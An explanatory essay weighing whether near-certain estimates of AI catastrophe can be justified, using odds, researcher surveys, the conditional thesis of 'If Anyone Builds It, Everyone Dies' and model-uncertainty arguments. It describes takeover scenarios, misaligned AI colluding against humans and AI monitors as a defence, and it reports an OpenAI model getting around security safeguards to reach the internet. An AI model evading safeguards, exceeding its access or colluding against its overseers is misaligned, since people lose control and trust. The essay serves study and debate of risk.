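# Can any argument justify near-certainty of AI catastrophe?

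## What do estimates above 90 percent claim, and who makes them?

An AI catastrophe is one in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Estimates of its probability, half-jokingly called P(doom) in the field, range from below 0.01 percent to above 99.9 percent. A small group, the pessimists, put it above 90 percent. The moderates also take the danger seriously, and some work on it full time, but they give lower estimates and doubt that anyone can justify such confidence.

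Both groups worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The pessimists expect somebody to build one before anybody knows how to align it, meaning how to get it to pursue what its makers or humanity want. They expect it to pursue something else, and they think humans will then be unable to stop it. Most moderates grant that all of this could happen, but the two groups disagree about how much confidence the reasoning justifies.

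### Probability and odds

These figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. They are not based on frequencies, because nobody can count how many civilisations have survived building a superintelligence. A person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 percent should be willing to risk nine dollars to win one by betting on it, if the bet could be paid out.

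Some critics think this makes the numbers worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A single forecast of extinction does badly by that standard, because nobody would be alive to check it if it came true. But we can still test the forecaster on many other claims, by checking whether those they give 90 percent turn out to be true nine times in ten.

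Odds show more clearly than percentages how much stronger a claim becomes near the top of the scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). So 50 percent is 1 to 1, 90 percent is 9 to 1, 99 percent is 99 to 1 and 99.9 percent is 999 to 1. Adding nine percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.4 when starting from 50 percent, but by 11 when starting from 90 percent. Each further 9 in the percentage, as in 99.9 or 99.99, multiplies the odds by about ten.

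This matters because evidence multiplies odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it is not. Someone who starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, needs evidence with a combined ratio of 81 to reach 90 percent, 891 to reach 99 percent, and 8,991 to reach 99.9 percent.

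### What the number covers

Two people who agree about the future can give very different probabilities of catastrophe if they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the probability that AI would drive an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 percent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, answered 70 percent. Such an event would be terrible, but humanity would survive it with its future intact, so these high figures provide little evidence about the probability of extinction.

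The same effect appears in the estimates of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI. In April 2023 he gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Newspapers reported the 50 percent figure. It includes futures that humans ruin without losing control to a machine, so part of it falls outside the definition of AI catastrophe above.

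The time span attached to an estimate can also change in reporting. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, supported him with an estimate of the risk. The body of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10 percent within the next decade, which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which leaves only a few years.

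The time span an estimate covers can matter a lot. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent risk per decade would compound to 65 percent over a century, and about 21 percent per decade would compound to 90 percent. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant. Most people expect it to be highest in the years when superintelligence first appears, and if humanity gets through those years safely, the later risk may be small. Still, an estimate without a date is hard to compare with others.

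Many estimates are also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate alongside two higher ones. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no time span. Irving's figure, as he later stated it, assumes that somebody creates superintelligence. Neither man has therefore given an overall probability of extinction.

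### Who gives which figure

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the alignment problem for two decades. Lists of estimates usually put Yudkowsky above 95 percent, without a date or time span. His most prominent published claim is the conditional one in the title of his September 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

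Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, made the more specific claim that ruin from artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is more than 90 percent likely within our lifetimes. He based this estimate on a list of things that all have to go right. His more recent wording is less precise. In September 2026 he told Scripps News that everyone on Earth dying is "the most likely outcome", which someone with a 55 percent estimate could also say. Quotations like this can't substitute for a numerical estimate, so this one isn't evidence that he has lowered his.

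Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimates. In 2024 he put the probability that AI eliminates humanity within a century at 99.9 percent, and figures as high as 99.999999 percent are also attributed to him. In odds, the first is 999 to 1 and the second is nearly 100 million to 1, which makes the second claim about a hundred thousand times stronger, even though the percentages look similar. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, and only an argument of roughly that kind could possibly justify such odds.

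| Person | Estimate | Date | Event, time span and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 2024 | Extinction within a century |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | undated | Catastrophe, no span given |
| Soares | above 90% | July 2022 | Ruin within our lifetimes |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | above 90% | April 2025 | Catastrophe, no span given |
| Connor Leahy, AI researcher | 90% or more | November 2024 | Catastrophe, no span given |
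| Marcus Williams | 70% | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | 2026 | Extinction, if superintelligence is built |
| Paul Christiano | about 20% | April 2023 | AI takeover |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade |
| Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | above 10% | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
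| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | April 2024 | Extinction, no span given |

The moderates have changed their estimates, mostly upwards. Carlsmith put the risk at about 5 percent in his 2021 report and doubled that figure a year later. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20 percent to above 80 in the two years to December 2023, which puts him just below the pessimists. Christiano now describes the risk without giving a percentage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He sounds more worried about the near future than he did in 2023, but nobody can derive a revised estimate of the total risk from that.

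Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the risk in June 2024. His own impression was above 50 percent, but he said 10 to 20 percent after taking everything into account, including other informed people's disagreement with him. Adjusting for disagreement may explain a good part of the gap between pessimists and moderates, since people who defer a little to their colleagues give lower estimates than their own arguments would suggest.

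At the other end, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. He put the probability below 0.01 percent, which means odds of more than 9,999 to 1 against. Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1 in favor, so LeCun's estimate is further from even odds, and doubts about extreme confidence apply to it too.

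### What surveys of researchers show

A list of famous names is a poor sample, because people with striking views are asked for them more often. AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to get a better one by surveying authors from the leading AI conferences and journals. Its *FAQ* on the method lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, with answers from 2,778 researchers. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three wordings, each put to a different group. The general wording drew a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. With a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent, which is the source of the often-quoted "about 14 percent". The third wording asked about extinction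 or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. Logically, this should not be higher than the median for the general wording, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Evidently many respondents had no settled number in mind, so a difference of five points between surveys means little.

The newest survey round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across the three wordings, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes it as a sign that the field agrees on nothing because a quarter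 of respondents answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more.

Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers answered, and the sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published, and AI had advanced very fast in that time.

Near-certainty is rare in these data. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at most about one researcher in twenty answered above 70 percent, and fewer answered above 90. Even among 59 leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work surveyed in February 2026, a group selected for concern about AI risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent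 disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began, but the attendees had chosen to come, and the question they answered described AI development as "unimpeded". In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of AI researchers named the existential threat as their greatest worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misuse or disinformation.

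In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question, word for word. The median answer was 10.0 percent and the mean was 10.2, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8. The models agreed much more closely than humans do, but their agreement adds almost no independent evidence. Models train on human writing, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, though Kauk treats price only as a rough stand-in for capability.

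These surveys don't refute the pessimists. Most respondents work on making AI more capable and have no particular training in forecasting or alignment, so the majority could be wrong. But the median researcher in the latest survey puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 9, while the pessimist puts them at 9 to 1 or higher. A pessimist who starts from the median researcher's odds therefore needs arguments strong enough to multiply them by at least 81.

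### The moderates' charge

In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered a case in which transformative AI arrives very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in that case below 10 percent or above 90. Moderates give three reasons for thinking that nobody can be so sure.

They point out that the framework may be flawed. An argument can reach 99 percent through valid steps that start from a mistaken picture of how AI systems work or will develop. Experts hold at least two very different pictures, and someone who reasons entirely within one should still assign some probability to the other being right.

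Some pessimists report that whenever they try to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence turns out well, the story becomes implausible. Moderates reply that this partly reflects the limits of the pessimists' imagination. The future has often gone in ways that nobody had described beforehand, and some of the outcomes nobody has thought of yet might be good.

The last reason is that people who say they are nearly certain about hard questions are wrong far more often than their stated odds allow, and moderates see no reason why forecasts about AI should be an exception. An estimate of 90 percent leaves a one in ten chance to cover all of these doubts and every ordinary way things might go well, while an estimate of 99.9 percent leaves one in a thousand.

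## Is the claim easier to defend when it is conditional on superintelligence being built?

A pessimist can allow for some of these doubts by making a weaker claim. "Everyone will die" is a forecast about AI, engineering and politics, while "everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence" leaves open whether anybody will. An engineer can be nearly certain that an old bridge would collapse under a sixty-tonne lorry without knowing whether such a lorry will ever cross it. The best-known argument for AI catastrophe takes this conditional form.

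### The book's thesis and its conditions

The central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has more conditions than the title. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) quotes the sentence in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare.

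Their argument is only about superintelligence, which they define as a system "smarter than humanity collectively". No existing system comes close to that.

Current techniques are those used to build large language models. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in repetitive structures, and an optimization algorithm adjusts those numbers while processing trillions of words. The resulting system works, but nobody can determine its behavior from the numbers. The condition excludes a superintelligence that people had designed piece by piece. It also excludes one built with today's methods if researchers had learned to check such a system's goals, because their understanding would no longer resemble present understanding.

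On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added a rough time limit. When the host asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, provided that people build it "anytime soon", with modern methods and today's understanding. *Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the hidden conditions to the title in brackets and words one of them as "under anything like present conditions". That is broader than the book's own wording, because strict laws or more careful companies could be enough to make the condition false, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

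Critics often drop the claim's conditions. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* treats the book's title as its thesis and restates it as a claim about anyone building "AI", which would include existing systems. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book's two authors believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone.

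The Reason review has some basis for this, because Yudkowsky and Soares also forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". They point out that company executives are planning to build it and stand to profit, that AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and that no law of physics keeps machines below human intelligence. But this forecast is separate from the book's conditional claim and rests on separate evidence. It could come true without the book's condition ever being met, for example if somebody builds a superintelligence in 2150 by a method nobody has thought of yet.

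### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

The two kinds of estimate are related by a simple formula:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built)

The last term covers catastrophes that weaker AI systems cause. Most pessimists think it is small, so we can leave it out at first. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 97 percent likely if superintelligence is built, and that there is an 80 percent chance it will be built. Her overall estimate is 0.97 × 0.80, or about 78 percent, which is well short of near-certainty. To reach 90 percent overall, she must think the chance that superintelligence is built is at least 0.90 / 0.97, or about 93 percent.

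| Conditional estimate | Overall estimate if the chance of building is 80% | Chance of building needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 73% | 99% |
| 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 97% | 78% | 93% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

As the table shows, a stronger argument about alignment can raise the overall figure only a little. Even proof that superintelligence kills everyone would leave this person's estimate at 80 percent. Putting the last term back in adds only one percentage point if she gives weaker AI a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the worlds without superintelligence.

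The book's condition also has several parts, and each can fail. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that superintelligence is coming, and 85 percent sure that if it comes, people will have built it with something like present techniques and understanding. She then gives the whole condition an 81 percent chance of being met. If she thinks catastrophe is 97 percent likely when it is met, the chance of both is 78 percent. She should also count superintelligence built in other ways, and if she gives those cases an even chance of ending in catastrophe, her total rises to about 85 percent.

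In 2022, Soares went further than the conditional claim, writing of ruin within our lifetimes that "my unconditional p(ruin) is nonetheless >90%". By "unconditional" he meant that he had allowed for ways of avoiding the alignment problem altogether, such as someone producing a fast and accurate computer copy of a human brain before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). His figure covers only misaligned AI, not the risk that people misuse an AI that does what they want.

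An estimate like that includes a forecast about timing. Misaligned AGI can have a more than 90 percent chance of ruining the world within our lifetimes only if there is a more than 90 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within our lifetimes. The post contains hardly any argument for this. Soares listed many things that have to go right once AGI is on the way, and one commenter objected that AGI might be further off than people think. Soares attributed his remaining few percent to the possibility that he is wrong about humanity's competence, that his whole model is off, or that humanity barely succeeds. He did not list a long delay, though a more competent humanity might arrange one.

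According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. For that to be right, there must be only a 0.5 percent combined chance that nobody builds a dangerous AI in Roose's lifetime, that somebody does but people survive, or that Roose dies of something else first. Yudkowsky may not have meant the number so literally, but if he did, it is much harder to defend than the conditional thesis of his book.

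### What the condition takes away

The conditional claim is easier to defend because defending it doesn't require predicting whether governments will ban superintelligence, companies will pause for decades, progress will stall for technical reasons, or some other method will replace today's. People are bad at forecasting all of these.

The conditional claim is also easier to agree with. A moderate who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence could accept the 97 percent conditional estimate and still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 29 percent. On a list of P(doom) figures she would look like an opponent of the pessimists, although she agrees with them about how dangerous superintelligence would be. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a forum post, puts the chance of doom at about 90 percent if AGI arrives, but it also calls for a global moratorium. If such a moratorium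 has a reasonable chance of succeeding, the same reasoning leads to an overall estimate below 90 percent.

The conditional estimate is more useful to anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence, because an overall estimate already includes a guess about what people will decide. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and societies. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with that, but they differ with him over which choices matter. Amodei thinks careful building can make the risks "very small" (quoted from the same essay in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Yudkowsky and Soares think that, with present knowledge, only the choice not to build would help.

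Conditioning on superintelligence therefore doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 percent is even odds, while 97 percent is about 32 to 1. Possible bans or plateaus can't explain that gap, because both estimates are conditional on superintelligence being built. Some of the gap may come from the book's further conditions about techniques and understanding, and the rest must come from different views of what a superintelligence would do.

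Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the book's support for this conditional claim. They write that the book's title would lead readers to expect plenty of evidence that building superintelligence kills everyone, but that the book doesn't provide it.

### Putting the conclusion into the condition

You can make a conditional claim as easy to defend as you like by adding to the condition. "If somebody builds a superintelligence, and it is misaligned, and it is willing and able to defeat humanity, then there will be a catastrophe" is almost true by definition. Moderates accept it without changing their estimates, because all of the risk now depends on whether the condition will hold.

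One way to check whether a condition already assumes the conclusion is to ask whether someone who rejects the conclusion could still expect the condition to come true. "If anyone builds superintelligence" passes this test, since many moderates expect superintelligence and also expect to survive it. "If anyone builds a hostile superintelligence that can defeat humanity" fails, because hardly anyone could expect that and also expect humanity to keep control.

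The phrase about "present understanding" could make the claim impossible to disprove, because a defender could treat any good outcome as proof that understanding had improved. Suppose that in 2035 a company builds a superintelligence by scaling up today's training methods, and nobody dies. A defender of the book could reply that the company's understanding must have improved a great deal, or the result would have been different, and so the condition never held. To avoid this, a pessimist has to say beforehand what would count as understanding unlike today's, which might include a reliable way of reading a model's goals from its internal numbers.

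In his review, Kraus separates three questions that the short version of the claim combines: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares settle none of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for useful behavior but can produce strange goals, much as evolution produced humans who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, run tests and change course. He also thinks AI systems might help with alignment research before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds the more hopeful possibility "hard to rule out". That is a good reason not to say 99.5 percent, but a pessimist at 91 percent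 could accept it without changing her estimate.

Whether a misaligned AI would defeat humans depends a lot on how capable it is. As defenses, Kraus proposes tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read a more powerful system's memory and messages. He adds that by the time such a system exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might side with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another instead.

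Such measures look most promising against a system only moderately better than humans. They help less against one that is "smarter than humanity collectively", but that definition of superintelligence partly assumes the AI's victory, since a system that clever sounds like one that would win. In the comments under Soares's 2022 post, a reader called titotal complained that the post didn't list the AI's victory as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human Go play after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint but not proof.

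The conditional estimate is roughly the probability that a superintelligence would be misaligned times the probability that a misaligned one would defeat humanity. To reach 97 percent, someone needs to put about 98.5 percent on each. Someone who puts 80 percent on each, which is still pessimistic, gets 64 percent.

Kraus's remaining question is what happens in the years before superintelligence, which affects whether it gets built at all. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus considers this implausible, because job losses, scams and accidents would probably alarm people long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". They also warn that methods tested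 on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus answers that this warning assumes a sudden jump in ability, which may not happen.

### Will anyone build it?

Events in late 2026 bear directly on that exchange. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

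Kraus was right to doubt that part of the story, since neither company behaved like Sable's makers. But they haven't decided against building superintelligence. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development hard to achieve and undesirable, and that Anthropic's smaller research runs continue. Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that "progress will still seem fast" during a slowdown.

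OpenAI's position is less clear. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. But the limits Altman proposes would rise as safety methods improve, so they regulate the approach to superintelligence without ruling it out.

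The pauses did not stop new models from appearing. On November 19, the blogger Zvi listed new releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *AI #195*. Ten days later, the *Financial Times* reported that the new head of Google DeepMind had attributed the faster progress of its Gemini models partly to AI helping to improve AI, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). There is also financial pressure to keep developing models. Anthropic had completed the largest stock market flotation in history less than two weeks before it announced its delay. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought in September that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

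Governments could do more than companies. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that American lawmakers including Bernie Sanders presented a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence. The Democrats then won the midterm elections decisively. 凤凰网's *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026) says this made safety legislation more likely, and reports that Amodei wants Congress to give the government the power to halt development on safety grounds. A power to halt is much weaker than a permanent ban, and an American ban would not bind other countries. Because the book's title says "anyone", a single builder in any country would meet the claim's condition.

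People who want a global pause disagree about how likely it is. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that the AI safety community thought a pause unlikely until about 2023, and that the chances seemed better after ChatGPT got the public's attention. He wants people to keep working for a pause but to prepare for not getting one. He suggests that, without a pause, careful companies should use whatever lead they have, perhaps two months or six, for alignment research. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander as believing that a global pause is the best plan but "probably won't happen".

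All this supports a high probability that somebody eventually builds a superintelligence, and a six-week delay barely changes an estimate that covers a lifetime. A 93 percent probability for the book's whole condition is much harder to justify, because the remaining 7 percent has to cover a lasting ban, a technical plateau, a change of methods and a real advance in understanding. The pauses matter more for that advance than for whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. Anthropic says it is using its extra weeks for security and alignment. If companies keep pausing for this purpose, a superintelligence may arrive on schedule or a little late, built by people who understand it better than anyone does now.

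## How does doubt about one's own argument limit the final probability?

Conditioning on superintelligence removes the doubt about whether anybody will build it, but a pessimist who has reasoned carefully about what happens next and arrived at 99 percent may still be wrong. Doubt about whether the argument or framework behind a probability is right is called model uncertainty. Three Oxford researchers gave the clearest treatment of it, though they were worried about experts who put the chance of a disaster at almost zero.

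### What a probability estimate leaves out

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They think it would be naive to accept that figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and its writers may have missed a flaw. They can check parts of their argument against each other, but they can't fully allow for the whole argument being wrong, because that would take a further argument, which could be wrong too.

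Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed. P(X|not A) is rarely zero, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

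Suppose you give the argument only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and you would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if it were. The second product is then one in a million, and the total is just over that. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies that knowledge to the particular case, and the calculations produce a number from the model. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, even if it isn't perfectly true. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the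 chance that the calculations are correct. If each of these chances is 95 percent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is about 86 percent.

"Probing the Improbable" gives historical examples of arguments that failed because of a flawed theory, model or calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which produces additional heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

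Ord and colleagues have to take their error rates from other fields. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Only flaws that are both serious and noticeable lead to retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. From evidence like this, Ord and colleagues consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable rough guess.

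These rates mostly measure errors in calculation, which are the easiest to count. An argument for AI catastrophe contains very little calculation and depends almost entirely on theory and model. For errors in theory and model, the paper gives cautionary examples instead of rates.

### The collider

Their main test case is particle accelerators. Some people feared that high-energy collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

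For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, one influential analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and his co-authors count around 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had just one chance in 10,000 of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. (This is the chance of a flaw and not of a disaster. To get the disaster you still have to multiply by the fallback.)

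The safety case had a flaw that experts had missed. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone can tell, the safety case's conclusion was right despite the flaw. Arguments for AI catastrophe could also contain a flaw that experts have missed, but finding one would not show that we are safe.

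The same issue arose again over black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

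Ord and his co-authors use a limit of 1,000 expected deaths as an illustration, at a time when 6.5 billion people were alive. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument has to be below 0.15 percent for the experiment to stay within the limit. They thought nobody had given a good reason for a figure that low, and they wanted more work done before anyone treated the safety report as final. The collider has since run without destroying anything, but this hardly counts against them, because they never predicted a disaster and a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have passed without incident too.

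"Probing the Improbable" praises the Giddings and Mangano paper for giving several arguments, each of which still applies if the one before it fails. The paper first argues that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. It then argues that black holes that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, and that cosmic-ray collisions would already have revealed any danger from charged ones. Finally, it argues that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments are each 85 percent likely to be sound, the chance that both are flawed is only about 2 percent, so a pessimist with several independent arguments could remove much of the doubt about their conclusion. But the arguments must really be independent. If they all assume that a superintelligence will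 pursue fixed goals single-mindedly, a mistake about that would undermine all of them.

### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander makes the same point with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a forecasting website's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Alexander would be far less confident than that, because programmers write bugs, political scientists get confused and staff mix up the candidates' names, all much more often than once in a billion. The model's figure is only the confidence inside the argument. Your confidence outside it also has to include how far you trust the model.

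Alexander argues that if a model is broken, you should move back towards the probability you held before you saw it, say 50 percent, because only good information can justify moving away from there. He is replying to the objection that a faulty model is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors cancel. He imagines a person who hallucinates an angel announcing the same probability of 999,999,999 in a billion. Nobody would accept that number on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

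His lottery example shows when such doubt makes no difference. A billion people play, and Bob has one ticket, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. You might be wrong about how the lottery works, or somebody may have rigged it. But you have no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for any other player, so his chance is still one in a billion. In the formula, the fallback equals the original estimate, so the chance of a flaw doesn't affect the result. Doubt about an argument changes your probability only to the extent that you would believe something different without that argument.

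To refute an extreme probability, a critic has to point out that the argument for it might be wrong and also say what the probability would be if the argument were wrong.

### The pessimist's two numbers

Suppose a pessimist's argument makes catastrophe 99 percent likely if it is sound, and she is 85 percent sure that it is. Without it she would put catastrophe at 30 percent. Her total is:

0.99 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.8865

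That is about 89 percent, down from 99 and just short of near-certainty. The chance she gives survival has risen from 1 percent to more than 11, and over nine tenths of it now comes from the possibility that she is mistaken. With the same fallback, she would need to be 87 percent sure of her argument to reach 90 percent, 94 percent sure to reach 95, and completely sure to stay at 99.

Doubt about the argument makes the highest estimates very hard to justify. Suppose an argument would make catastrophe certain if it were sound, and someone would put the probability at 30 percent if it were flawed. They could reach Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent only if the chance of a flaw was below about 1 in 700, which would make the whole argument almost as reliable as a single simple calculation. For the 99.999999 percent that people also attribute to him, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 70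 million.

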